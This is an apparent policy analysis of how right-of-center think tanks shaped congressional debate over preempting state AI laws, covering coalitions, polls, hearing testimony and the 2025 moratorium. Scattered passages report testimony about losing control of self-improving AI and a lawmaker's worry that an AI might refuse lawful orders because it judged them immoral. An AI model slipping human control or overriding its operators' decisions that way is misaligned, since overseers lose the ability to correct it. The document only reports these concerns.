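Signatures also don't show who did the work or how much each group cares about the issue. Americans for Prosperity led the January effort, and some signers may have only approved a draft. The number of signers is a poor measure of independent support, since trade associations and the industry-backed Build American AI signed alongside think tanks.

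A missing signature is even harder to interpret. AFPI signed neither letter but welcomed the framework. R Street may have disliked something in the March text, or it may have missed a deadline, since the letter came only four days after the framework's release.

### The Alliance for a Better Future

The main conservative coalition on the other side grew out of a Signal group chat. Littlejohn recalls that conservatives who work on AI policy formed the chat in the summer of 2025 to fight the moratorium. They met in September to prepare for another attempt at a moratorium and settled on the demand "no preemption without protection," meaning Congress should override state laws only if it passes its own strong protections. In the meantime, they would push for state laws, such as age limits on harmful AI companions.

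The group became the Alliance for a Better Future in March 2026. It said in its launch announcement that it would spend at least eight figures that year on policy work, advertising and public education. Tim Estes, an AI entrepreneur, is chairman, and Janet Kelly, a former Virginia health secretary, is chief executive.

Littlejohn describes a three-part agenda. The first part is to protect families, chiefly by holding technology companies responsible for harm to children. The second is to favor AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them, and to defend creators' property rights. The third is to protect the country's "digital borders" from foreign adversaries and to govern AI through federalism, which leaves the states a role. He compares good regulation to the work of the Army Corps of Engineers, which cannot stop a river but can keep it from flooding a town.

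The Alliance does not oppose AI. In *AI that works for Americans* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Kelly writes that the United States must beat China, and she rejects both stopping the technology and handing it over entirely to Washington. She also wants AI agents "kept on a leash" so that no system can do damage before anyone notices. That comes close to a concern about loss of control, but she proposes no particular law to address it.

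Accounts conflict on whether Heritage belongs to Alliance for a Better Future. The Alliance said at its launch that its policy council, which Littlejohn chairs, had representatives from nine organizations. It named five: Heritage, the Institute for Family Studies, the American Principles Project, the Family Policy Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The Daily Signal's *Pro-Family Tech Coalition Launches to Protect Kids From AI Threats* (2026) repeated the claim about Heritage and then added a correction: "Heritage is not part of the Alliance." A Heritage employee may have joined the council without Heritage joining the coalition, but neither organization explains the discrepancy. It is safer to rely on the correction, which means the Fox News list of members was probably wrong about Heritage.

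Offices should also not confuse the Alliance for a Better Future with Alliance for the Future, which signed both letters in favor of preemption. The similar names could explain why Gage grouped Littlejohn's coalition with the venture capitalists it was founded to oppose.

### What the polls asked

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) has used its own surveys to argue that preemption is unpopular, including among Republicans.

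| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 763 people who voted in 2024 | Support or oppose legislation to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | 55% oppose, 18% support, 27% unsure |
| September 2025 | 2,000 | Should Congress put safer chatbots for children ahead of helping the AI industry, for example through preemption? | About 9 to 1 for child safety |
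| November 2025 | 1,000 | Support or oppose adding a provision to "a military spending bill" to block state AI regulation | 57% oppose, 19% support, 24% unsure |
| Published January 2026 | About 6,200 voters, nationally and in six states | Should states be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home? | 62% yes |

The June poll question in the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* described the House moratorium fairly accurately, since that provision blocked states from regulating AI for ten years and offered no federal rules in exchange. The question poorly describes the March 2026 framework, which pairs preemption with federal protections for children, so someone who opposes the moratorium could support the framework.

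"Block" is also a loaded word. A pollster on the other side might ask about "one national standard" instead of 50 sets of rules, and would probably get more support. Roughly a quarter of respondents were unsure in both June and November, so many people may have had no firm opinion before hearing the question.

The November poll, reported in the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, is also hard to interpret because respondents could have objected to putting AI policy in a military bill whatever they thought of preemption. Among Trump voters, 43 percent opposed the proposal, 25 percent supported it and 32 percent were unsure, so the result does not support the institute's claim that majorities in both parties rejected it. The September question is the least useful of the four because respondents had to choose between protecting children and helping an industry, when Congress could do both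 in one bill.

The Alliance's launch poll had a similar weakness. It asked voters to choose between a candidate who favors innovation with safeguards, especially for minors, and one who says the country cannot restrict AI because of China. Voters preferred the first by 77 percent to 13, but few preemption supporters in Congress would describe themselves as the second. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) used a better method in June, pairing most policy options with the strongest objection to each and trying several wordings for some questions. It found that voters preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation.

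The January 2026 survey is the most informative for Republican offices because it included an experiment. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked each respondent whether a policy position would make them more or less likely to vote for a hypothetical candidate. They randomly assigned the candidate's party and one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI regulation, or speeding up power permits for data centers.

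Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Preemption had little effect on Republican voters nationally, but the effect differed greatly between states. Republican voters turned against Republican candidates who supported preemption in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, and favored them in the states where he did worst. Toscano and Stone caution that people are unreliable judges of how a single issue would change their vote.

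They also conclude that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners" for politicians, but their own results from Democratic-leaning states contradict this. A Republican in Louisiana could cite the experiment to oppose preemption, while one in California could cite it in support.

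## Testimony and written comments to committees

Think tanks can send coalition letters to Congress uninvited, but their scholars can testify only if a committee invites them. Hearing transcripts are also better evidence of reach than letters, because they show which of a witness's arguments members took up, which they ignored, and which they had already made before the witness spoke.

### How committees choose witnesses

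The majority picks most of the witnesses, but House rules entitle the minority to call its own on at least one day. The parties usually settle this in advance by giving the minority one seat on the panel, which House Oversight marks in its transcripts. House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), the record of a hearing on September 17, 2025, lists Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution as the minority witness. The other two witnesses were Sam Hammond of FAI and the president of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group. The U.S. House of Representatives transcript of another Oversight hearing that June lists Thierer among the witnesses and marks the security expert Bruce Schneier as the minority's choice.

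Minority members can use their question time as they like and ask to put documents in the record. At the September 18 hearing on state AI laws, transcribed in the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), Hank Johnson of Georgia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, submitted a letter from 17 Republican governors who opposed the 2025 moratorium. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, objected to the word "Californication" in the hearing's title. But neither could change the hearing's subject, which Darrell Issa, the Republican chairman, had chosen.

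An invitation shows that the committee's staff knew a scholar's work and expected it to be useful to the chair, but not that the scholar changed anyone's mind. Before Thierer spoke on September 18, Issa had said that China duplicates, Europe regulates, and about a thousand state bills threatened to create a "patchwork." Thierer then made much the same case. The May 2025 hearing at Energy and Commerce was similar. Its chairman, Gus Bilirakis, warned that heavy-handed rules could stop the next great American company, according to the committee's *Subcommittee on CMT Holds Hearing on Seizing America's AI Opportunity*.

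Issa could have picked up the argument from Thierer's earlier writing, the White House, or technology companies. In May 2025, Thierer and Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas law school, had argued for preemption in a Lawfare article called "1,000 AI Bills." Both men were among the four witnesses who testified on September 18.

### Who has testified

Thierer (2024) testified before the Joint Economic Committee, probably at the Republicans' request, since a Democrat, Martin Heinrich, was chair. Chilson testified on two consecutive days in April 2025. The first hearing, according to Citizens Against Government Waste, was an Oversight hearing on data centers and electricity. The next day, Chilson (2025) told a Judiciary subcommittee that AI did not lack competition and that overregulation was the biggest threat to it. Another witness, Coniglio (2025), gives the title of that hearing in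 *Testimony Before the House Judiciary Committee Regarding Artificial Intelligence Trends in Innovation*.

| Date | Committee and hearing | Witness | Main request or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | House Oversight subcommittee, "White House Overreach on AI" | Thierer, R Street | The White House's role in AI policy |
| June 4, 2024 | Joint Economic Committee, "Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance" | Thierer, R Street | AI as a source of growth |
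| April 1, 2025 | House Oversight subcommittee, "America's AI Moonshot" | Chilson, Abundance Institute | Data centers and power |
| April 2, 2025 | House Judiciary subcommittee, "Artificial Intelligence: Examining Trends in Innovation and Competition" | Chilson, Abundance Institute | Avoid overregulation |
| April 2025 | House Science subcommittee, on DeepSeek | Thierer, R Street | Competition with Chinese developers |
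| May 21, 2025 | House Energy and Commerce subcommittee, "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership" | Thierer, R Street | Protect developers from European and state rules |
| June 5, 2025 | House Oversight | Thierer, R Street | AI and the federal government |
| September 17, 2025 | House Oversight subcommittee, "Shaping Tomorrow" | Hammond, FAI | Monitor frontier models, study how to control them, keep chip controls |
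| September 18, 2025 | House Judiciary subcommittee, "AI at a Crossroads" | Thierer, R Street | Override state rules on frontier models and bias audits |
| April 2026 | House select committee on China | Mahmood, AFPI | Chinese copying of American models |
| June 11, 2026 | Senate Banking, "AI and the American Dream" | Rinehart, AEI | Evidence on AI and productivity |
| June 11, 2026 | Senate Banking, "AI and the American Dream" | Feith, Hudson | Stronger export controls |
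| June 30, 2026 | House Energy and Commerce subcommittee, "American Global Competitiveness at 250" | Chilson, Abundance Institute | Technology bills, including one on open models |

The table is incomplete because each committee keeps its own records and no public index sorts witnesses by employer. It includes nobody from Heritage, American Compass or Cato, but people from those groups may have testified. Senate hearings are probably the largest gap.

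Thierer and Chilson account for nine of the 13 appearances. If the full record is similar, Republican committees have heard the free-market case in person far more often than the populist one. This may be because chairs agree with it more. Thierer has also worked on technology policy for decades, so a committee preparing a hearing at short notice knows what to expect from him.

### What Thierer asked the Judiciary subcommittee to do

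In his written statement for September 18, Thierer (2025) said Congress could either try another moratorium or override particular kinds of state law. He then described how he would do the latter.

He would have Congress start by barring states from regulating frontier models or the companies that build them, because one state's rules affect the whole country and their costs outweigh any local benefit. He added that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence to judge the risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would oversee the safety and security of frontier models instead.

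Thierer would also stop states from requiring audits or impact assessments meant to catch discrimination before anyone uses a system. Existing civil rights laws would apply, and only the federal government could add new requirements of this kind. NIST and CAISI would run a permanent working group of federal and state members to handle remaining disputes. The group could agree on common definitions for terms such as "high risk" AI and "consequential decision", which state bills define differently, and for terms in child-safety bills.

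States could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and discrimination after harm occurs, and decide how their own police, schools and election offices use AI. Thierer also suggested that they try "sandboxes," in which a company tests a product under relaxed rules, and "right to compute" laws like Montana's, which protect access to computing.

Thierer's proposal on frontier models includes more federal oversight than his general preference for light regulation would suggest. But he is firmer about overriding state rules, which he says Congress *should* do, than about giving NIST and CAISI more authority and money, which he says it *can* do. A committee could adopt the override and leave out the oversight, and states would lose a power that no federal agency gained. The White House framework of March 2026 took roughly that form. Thierer also doesn't say whether developers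 would have to submit their models for testing or what would happen if a model failed.

He cites precedents for preemption, but they differ in whether Congress set federal rules of its own. Congress replaced state rules on railroad safety and medical devices with binding federal safety rules. Two other laws are closer to what he wants. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating fares and routes after the federal government had decided to leave them to the market, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from taxing internet access but did not create a federal tax.

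Jamie Raskin, the full committee's senior Democrat, asked at the hearing whether Congress had ever removed state laws simply to give itself time to think. Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, couldn't recall a case, but the 1998 tax law, which Thierer had named in his opening remarks, is a partial answer. Still, a ban on taxes is a weak precedent for a ban on safety rules, because people are seldom injured when a state doesn't collect a tax.

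### A borrowed cost estimate

Early in his statement, Thierer warns that state AI rules could be more costly and confusing than Europe's. He gives no dollar figure. His footnote cites two articles by AEI's Will Rinehart, the second published nine days before the hearing.

*The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) examines AB 1018, a bill on automated systems that make consequential decisions about people. Rinehart asked four large language models to estimate the cost of compliance. In the version published by AEI, the result is between $2 million and $6 million per firm over ten years. If only 5 percent of businesses had to comply, the total for the economy could range from billions of dollars to the low trillions. Rinehart says that the estimates vary widely and that the economy-wide figures include more companies than the law would probably cover.

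A range from billions to trillions is too wide to guide a vote. The four models' estimates aren't independent, because the models learned from much of the same text, and none had records of compliance spending because the law did not yet exist. The article also covers a single California bill about automated decisions, so it has little bearing on frontier models and can't show by itself that state laws would cost companies more than Europe's do. Rinehart's earlier article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), has a firmer basis. It drew on California's privacy rules and on regulations under President Biden's AI order, and concluded that compliance could cost billions.

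Rinehart acknowledged these limits, but Thierer left them out of his sentence. A staffer reading the testimony would see a claim about cost with two citations, but would have to open the articles to learn how Rinehart reached his numbers.

### What members took up

Six Republicans spoke at the September 18 hearing, and three of them questioned Thierer. Laurel Lee of Florida came closest to his recommendations when she asked how Congress might give NIST or CAISI more authority over standards for frontier models, and whether one federal body should be responsible. Thierer talked mostly about the states, which he said were imposing "very technocratic" designs that they lacked the expertise to get right. He noted that the Biden administration had created the testing center and the Trump administration had kept it, but he did not say what new authority it needed, so Lee got little she could put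 in a bill.

Scott Fitzgerald of Wisconsin had already formed an opinion when he asked what would happen if the United States copied Europe. He had just returned from a trip there with the full committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, and said businesses had told him that advance regulation was killing small firms. Thierer answered that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital technology companies were American and only two were European. Europe also has less venture capital and more divided markets, so those numbers don't show how much regulation contributed to the American lead.

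Issa's closing questions were mostly about what preemption would leave in place. He wanted each witness to agree that people could still sue under state law when AI harmed them. Several parents whose children had died or suffered harm after using chatbots or other online services attended, and Issa promised that any new law would take account of what had happened to them. Thierer agreed that state laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection should survive. He also said nobody would want "50 FDAs" or 50 aviation agencies. This is a good argument for uniform rules, but it is awkward for Thierer as an opponent of licensing because the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration both require approval in advance.

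Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told Thierer that the moratorium had failed and asked what Congress should regulate. Thierer said it could build on CAISI's work and borrow ideas from California and New York. Lieu then described four states with different testing rules, one requiring tests in 27 areas and another in 35, and asked Richards how a company with a single model could comply. Richards admitted that it would be very challenging. He said he opposed only broad preemption and would welcome a reasonable federal law that overrode the states. Frazier called SB 53, a California bill on frontier developers, the "least bad" state measure he had seen. He liked its disclosure rules and whistleblower protections but wanted Congress, rather than the states, to adopt them.

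By then Issa, the Republican chairman, had also conceded, when Lofgren, a Democrat, objected to preemption without a federal replacement, that it "would not be well received." The remark was significant coming eleven weeks after the moratorium's defeat, but the Senate's 99-to-1 vote probably influenced him more than anything the witnesses said.

R Street Institute's own summary, *Testimony in Review*, is narrower. It describes a discussion of how preemption could give innovators clarity. An office that wants to know how the argument was received would need to read the transcript.

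### Chilson and the open-model bill

On June 30, 2026, Chilson testified to an Energy and Commerce subcommittee alongside Jason Fiorillo of the robot maker Boston Dynamics (House Energy and Commerce Democrats, *Hearing on "American Global Competitiveness at 250"*, 2026). It was a legislative hearing, so members were considering specific bills and drafts.

Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said China was dominating open-source AI and asked how it had got ahead. Chilson replied that Chinese companies "had no alternative" to releasing open models because they could not keep up with America's closed frontier models, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Legislative Hearing on American Economic Competitiveness, Supply Chains* (2026). Four weeks later Swanson, at Heritage, wrote that Chinese open models had nearly caught up with the best American ones.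 Both favor light regulation, but a member relying on Chilson would feel less urgency about China than one relying on Swanson.

Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act passed the subcommittee on September 1. It directs the Commerce Department to promote American open models and identify what holds them back, according to his office's *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). Chilson's written testimony cited a draft of the bill, so the idea was already in writing before he spoke. He may have influenced later changes, which would show up in a comparison of the June draft with the September text.

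### Letters and written answers

A group that is not invited to testify can send a letter for the hearing record. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation did this in January 2026 for a House Science subcommittee hearing on the White House's AI Action Plan. Its *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* supports renewing the National AI Initiative Act, so that federal work such as AI evaluations would have a lasting basis in law instead of depending on the executive branch. Committees sometimes ask for comments too, as Energy and Commerce did before R Street sent its April 2025 case for a moratorium.

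Members usually add letters to the record by unanimous consent, and colleagues rarely object. The House transcript of the May 2025 Energy and Commerce hearing lists letters from a technology council in Arizona, a civic group in Chattanooga and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, among others. On September 18, Issa added one from Americans for Prosperity about the dangers of 50 separate state regimes. A letter's inclusion shows that at least one member was willing to add it, but not that anyone else read it.

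Written questions after a hearing get less attention than the hearing itself but may matter more, because a scholar who receives them can send the committee detailed suggestions without an opposing witness present to dispute them. The Judiciary transcript lists follow-up questions from Issa to Thierer, Frazier and the fourth witness, David Bray of the Stimson Center, but none to Richards.

### Who raises catastrophic risk

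Thierer's September 2025 statement refers to safety and national security but does not describe how AI might cause mass harm. Two other people at that hearing did. Frazier said AI had made it easier for bad actors to create biological weapons and that defenses had not kept pace. He argued that this supported preemption because only the federal government should deal with threats to the nation.

Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, went further in a five-minute speech that contained no questions. He said that even AI's creators largely do not understand how it works, that many people expect it to reach an "escape velocity" once it can improve itself, and that "we only get one shot" at getting it right. He wanted more federal money for safety and alignment research. He also praised the incident reports and published safety protocols in California's latest bill, though, like Thierer, he strongly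 opposed letting California set national policy.

Hammond, of FAI, a right-of-center think tank, had raised the same danger the day before, telling a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee that AI systems were starting to help build their successors. He cited a finding by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. He asked the government to monitor frontier models in real time and to fund research on understanding and controlling them, because he said the companies were underinvesting in it.

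Republicans invited both the witness most worried about losing control of AI and the trade group's president, who asked for a ten-year pause on enforcing state AI laws. The Democrats' witness, Turner Lee, doubted that human-level AI or existential threats were near and wanted Congress to focus on bias, jobs and consumer protection.

Nancy Mace of South Carolina, who chaired the hearing, asked Hammond for his biggest concern about AI that builds its own successors. "That we lose control in some manner," he said. He meant control over either the systems or who has them. Mace took this to mean attacks on power grids and computer systems, and then mentioned stolen medical records. Eric Burlison of Missouri read a passage by the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines. Burlison later asked how anyone could give AI reliable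 values when people disagree about their own, and Hammond told him the problem was unsolved.

Nobody asked Hammond for a bill on control research, but chips got a more practical response. He described the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on chips bound for China, and Mace asked whether the House had a version. She also asked who was handling the Chip Security Act when he described it. Her questions were small, but they are the clearest sign in either September transcript that a Republican was learning something she might act on from a think tank witness.

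Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had already testified about superintelligence to a Republican-led committee that June. His testimony appears in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Beall, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said the United States was in one race with China for commercial and military power and another toward artificial superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems.

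Beall asked Congress for a classified program to test models for loss of control and for use as weapons. If uncontrollable AI seemed imminent, he said, Washington should consider narrow talks with Beijing about limits each side could verify. He presented these proposals alongside ideas the committee already liked, including stricter protection of American technology, deregulation and a military "twice as lethal at half the cost." That probably made his warning easier for Republicans to hear, but it also let them accept his advice on China and ignore the rest.

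Before any witness spoke, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and announced a bill to make advanced AI comply with human values and laws. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, spoke mainly about smuggled chips and his Chip Security Act. Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist, warned that the country could lose if it let its fears slow it down.

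A year later, the White House set up a classified test of AI models' hacking ability, but only after Mythos had alarmed the banks. Beall's earlier proposal shares an unusual feature with the president's order, but the alarm over Mythos is enough to explain the order. The order also omits the loss-of-control tests that made Beall's request distinctive.

AI companies are another source of warnings. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified beside Beall, and in September Hammond cited recent testimony in which Clark predicted transformative AI as early as the end of 2026. The forecast thus reached Oversight Republicans through a think tank they had invited. An office that shares Swanson's suspicions about Anthropic would want to know its source, while one that trusts Hammond may care more that he found it credible. Tech Policy Press lists four witnesses at a Republican-led hearing on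 how frontier models affect cybersecurity, including Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but no right-of-center think tank.

By April 2026 some members were raising the subject themselves. Burlison opened an Oversight roundtable that month by urging leaders to embrace AI for economic growth, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026). The discussion then turned "toward the existential" as lawmakers described their anxieties, according to an account reproduced in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026). Their fears differed. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican and former Navy SEAL, worried that an AI system might stop American forces from using lethal force because it had judged the action immoral. His concern was excessive moral restraint in AI, which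 research on controlling AI could also address.

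## Tracing one proposal: the moratorium on state AI laws

The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws is the best available test of whether a think tank's idea can reach a committee's bill, although Congress never enacted it. Adam Thierer of R Street proposed a moratorium in May 2024. He then presented the idea at a hearing and sent it to the committee that later wrote the House version. The Senate voted on a moratorium 13 months after his proposal. Dated documents record most of these steps, but not the private conversations among staff and lobbyists.

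### The learning period

Thierer set out the idea in R Street Institute's *Getting AI policy right through a learning period moratorium*, which appeared just after Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law. R Street uses "learning period" to mean a moratorium that gives lawmakers time to see which AI harms arise. Thierer wanted Congress to rule out a new general-purpose AI regulator, licensing schemes, open-ended liability for algorithms, and state or local laws that would interfere with a national market during that period. States would have kept some traditional powers, including those over education, insurance and law enforcement. Federal agencies would have had to study how their existing rules already applied to AI.

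Thierer modeled his moratorium mainly on two earlier laws. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which he cited again at the Judiciary hearing in 2025, began as a three-year moratorium on state and local internet taxes, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 kept federal regulators from burdening the new business of private human spaceflight. Thierer's moratorium would have restrained both states and federal agencies.

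Thierer took the proposal to the Joint Economic Committee six days after publishing it. Other conservatives soon made similar arguments. In September 2024, James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform wrote in The Washington Times that Congress should preempt state AI laws as it had preempted internet taxes, and that it could do so without writing its own regulations.

### From a committee's question to the Senate floor

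In February 2025, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, set up a working group on data privacy. Its members were all Republicans, which the Center for American Progress complained about in its *Response to the House Energy & Commerce Privacy Working Group Request* (2025). The group then asked the public for comments. Nearly all the questions in the committee's *Privacy Working Group Request For Information* (2025) were about privacy, but one was about how a federal privacy law should "account for state-level AI frameworks."

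In R Street's *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) said that Congress should ideally preempt state barriers to AI comprehensively. But he thought this would be legally difficult and politically contentious, and he doubted that Congress could agree on a federal framework. He called a learning period "a way out of this predicament" because Congress could pause state AI laws first and settle the framework later.

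| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 29, 2024 | Thierer publishes the learning-period proposal |
| June 4, 2024 | Thierer presents it to the Joint Economic Committee |
| February 12, 2025 | Energy and Commerce announces its privacy working group |
| April 3, 2025 | R Street sends its comment |
| May 8, 2025 | Senator Ted Cruz asks AI executives about a "10 year learning period" |
| May 11, 2025 | Energy and Commerce releases budget text with a ten-year moratorium |
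| May 14, 2025 | The committee approves it, 29-24 |
| May 22, 2025 | The House passes the budget bill, 215-214 |
| June 5, 2025 | Senate Commerce ties the moratorium to broadband money |
| June 21, 2025 | The Senate parliamentarian allows the provision |
| June 30, 2025 | News spreads of a five-year compromise between Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn |
| July 1, 2025 | The Senate removes the moratorium, 99-1 |

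Thierer himself testified before Energy and Commerce on May 21, a week after the committee approved the moratorium, so his testimony can't explain that vote. The House vote on May 22 is also weak evidence of influence, because members were voting on President Trump's whole tax and spending bill. A Republican who disliked the moratorium could have stopped it only by defeating the bill.

Republicans put the moratorium in the budget bill because the Senate's reconciliation procedure lets a budget measure pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. But the Byrd rule lets senators strike provisions whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to a policy goal. The House text therefore placed the moratorium next to $500 million for modernizing the Commerce Department's computer systems with AI. At the committee's markup, Representative Jay Obernolte of California argued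 that the moratorium would "safeguard" this money, according to Inside Global Tech (2025).

Cruz, the chairman of Senate Commerce, instead made the $500 million in new broadband money depend on states pausing their AI rules. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) described this as dropping the House's ten-year ban. Alvarez (2025) disagrees in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a paper for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. She argues that Cruz's first text still worked as a nationwide ban and that he tied the ban to funding only after the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, raised concerns.

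By late June the provision also had a milder name in the bill, "temporary pause," as Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025) noted. The parliamentarian approved the provision but, unusually, reopened her decision five days later. The resulting revision clarified that a state would risk its earlier broadband grant only if it accepted some of the new money.

The last version, from Cruz and Blackburn, cut the pause to five years. It would have exempted state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and people's names, voices and likenesses, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That phrase would probably have led to lawsuits over which laws qualified.

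### What matched R Street's proposal

The House-passed version of the moratorium would have stopped states and localities from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI in interstate commerce. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) details its definitions and exceptions, so readers can compare the bill with what Thierer had asked for.

| Feature | R Street, 2024 and 2025 | House bill |
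|---|---|---|
| Duration | A limited period of unstated length | Ten years |
| Federal rules | Limits on new federal rules as well as state ones | No limits on Congress or federal agencies |
| State rules | Chiefly new ones, though the 2025 comment also named Colorado's 2024 law | Existing and future laws |
| Subject | At least frontier models; perhaps AI discrimination laws too | AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems |
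| Definitions | None | A broad definition for each of the three |
| Exemptions | In 2024, areas such as education, insurance and law enforcement; in both years, general laws already in force | Laws that make AI easier to deploy, laws that treat AI like comparable systems, reasonable fees, and criminal laws |

The main similarity is that both the proposal and the bill would temporarily stop states from regulating AI without first writing federal rules to replace theirs. Congress usually sets a federal standard when it overrides state law, so this shared omission is some evidence of a connection. The bill also covered the state measures that most worried Thierer in April 2025: Colorado's discrimination law and bills like California's SB 1047, which would have required safeguards against catastrophic harm from frontier models. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, but similar bills were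 pending in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts.

The biggest difference is that the bill left the federal government free to regulate. In 2024, under President Biden, Thierer had been as worried about federal agencies as about Colorado. By May 2025 Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers, and had less reason to limit federal regulation. The committee could easily have started from R Street's proposal and dropped the federal half, but it would also have targeted only the states if it had never read the proposal.

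R Street offered no definitions, so they must have come from somewhere else. They were very broad. An "automated decision system" included any process derived from statistical modeling that produces a score or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making." Ordinary credit-scoring software could fit that description.

Thierer's exemptions only partly match the bill's. Thierer and the House drafters both wanted to preserve general laws, such as those against fraud, that apply to AI and other technologies. This was a common position, and regulators who had no interest in a moratorium had also said that existing laws covered AI. The bill omits Thierer's 2024 exemptions for education, insurance and law enforcement. Alvarez argues that the moratorium would even have stopped a state from setting rules for how its own judges use AI.

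The 1998 law used as a precedent was also narrower than the bill. It concerned taxes on the internet and initially lasted three years. The AI moratorium would have lasted more than three times as long and applied to state laws on employment, health care, housing and elections.

### Where the House text could have come from

News reports credit Thierer with the idea. The Associated Press's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) states that he "first proposed" the moratorium, and Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces it to his 2024 article. Thierer said in an interview that he had floated the idea but had not written any of the language before Congress, according to the excerpt in R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. His denial is believable, given how far the text departs from his proposal,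 but staff could still have taken the concept from him.

The best sign that they did is Cruz's choice of words. At the end of a hearing on May 8, three days before the House text appeared, he asked four technology executives whether they would support a "10 year learning period" for states, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that he wasn't sure what that meant, so the phrase was apparently not yet common in the industry. But Cruz could have picked it up from space policy, since his committee oversees commercial space and Thierer's comment applies the same term to the 2004 limits on spaceflight regulation. Microsoft's Brad Smith, another witness, connected the question to a 2024 op-ed by Cruz and former Senator Phil Gramm, and recalled that Cruz had used the internet as his example.

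The committee's working group had already asked for comments on state AI laws before Thierer wrote to the committee, which complicates the case for R Street's influence. Others gave similar advice. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Jung 2025), from another technology think tank, urged the committee to preempt state AI rules through the federal privacy law. Thierer told the committee to deal with AI separately from privacy, and it did so five weeks later. That fits R Street's advice better than TechFreedom's, but the committee also had a budget bill about to move and no privacy bill ready.

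Thierer was also writing to people who already agreed with him that state AI laws were a problem. In his comment, he quotes Guthrie as saying that America should not "regulate like Europe or California regulates," Cruz against the European approach, and Obernolte on why 50 sets of state rules would be "an enormous barrier to entry." Quoting chairmen to their own committee is a sensible way to win support for a specific plan.

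Obernolte probably matters most here, since *House Republican* (Privacy Daily, 2025) reports that Guthrie called him instrumental in drafting the moratorium. In February 2025 Obernolte told a technology conference that Congress "can't preempt something with nothing." Three months later he was defending a bill that would block state AI laws without a federal framework to replace them. Thierer's argument for pausing the states before agreeing on a framework could have changed his mind. So could the budget bill, which offered a way around the 60-vote requirement but had little room for detailed AI rules. The budget bill seems the likelier cause because it also explains the timing.

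OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had also requested some form of preemption of state laws in their comments on the White House's AI Action Plan. The trade group TechNet went further and asked for a federal "moratorium on state legislation" about developing frontier models until national standards existed. Like the House bill, TechNet's proposal would have restrained only the states, but it covered a much narrower subject and had a different end point.

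Obsolete's sources disagree about the industry's role. A political consultant who advised opponents of the moratorium said it began as a coordinated effort by companies facing AI bills in several states. A lobbyist on the same side called it a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, and said the larger companies feared looking greedy. Both spoke anonymously and had an interest in presenting the moratorium as an industry project.

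In February 2026 Obernolte played down the moratorium, telling an industry conference that it had been "a messaging amendment," according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). He said its supporters never expected it to get out of Energy and Commerce, and that he was "flabbergasted" when the House passed it. The purpose, he added, was to show that the federal government should decide first which parts of AI policy belong to the states.

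His 2025 statements make this account hard to accept in full. That year he cited the states' attachment to their own privacy laws as "an object lesson" in why Congress needed a moratorium, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. He also prepared a defense under the Byrd rule, which a provision would need only if it reached the Senate. By 2026 he was promoting a framework that would combine preemption with federal rules, and he had good reason to distance himself from a plan that lost 99 to 1. If his later account is right, though, the committee's approval of the moratorium is weaker evidence of R Street's reach, because members may have been voting for a slogan they didn't expect to become law.

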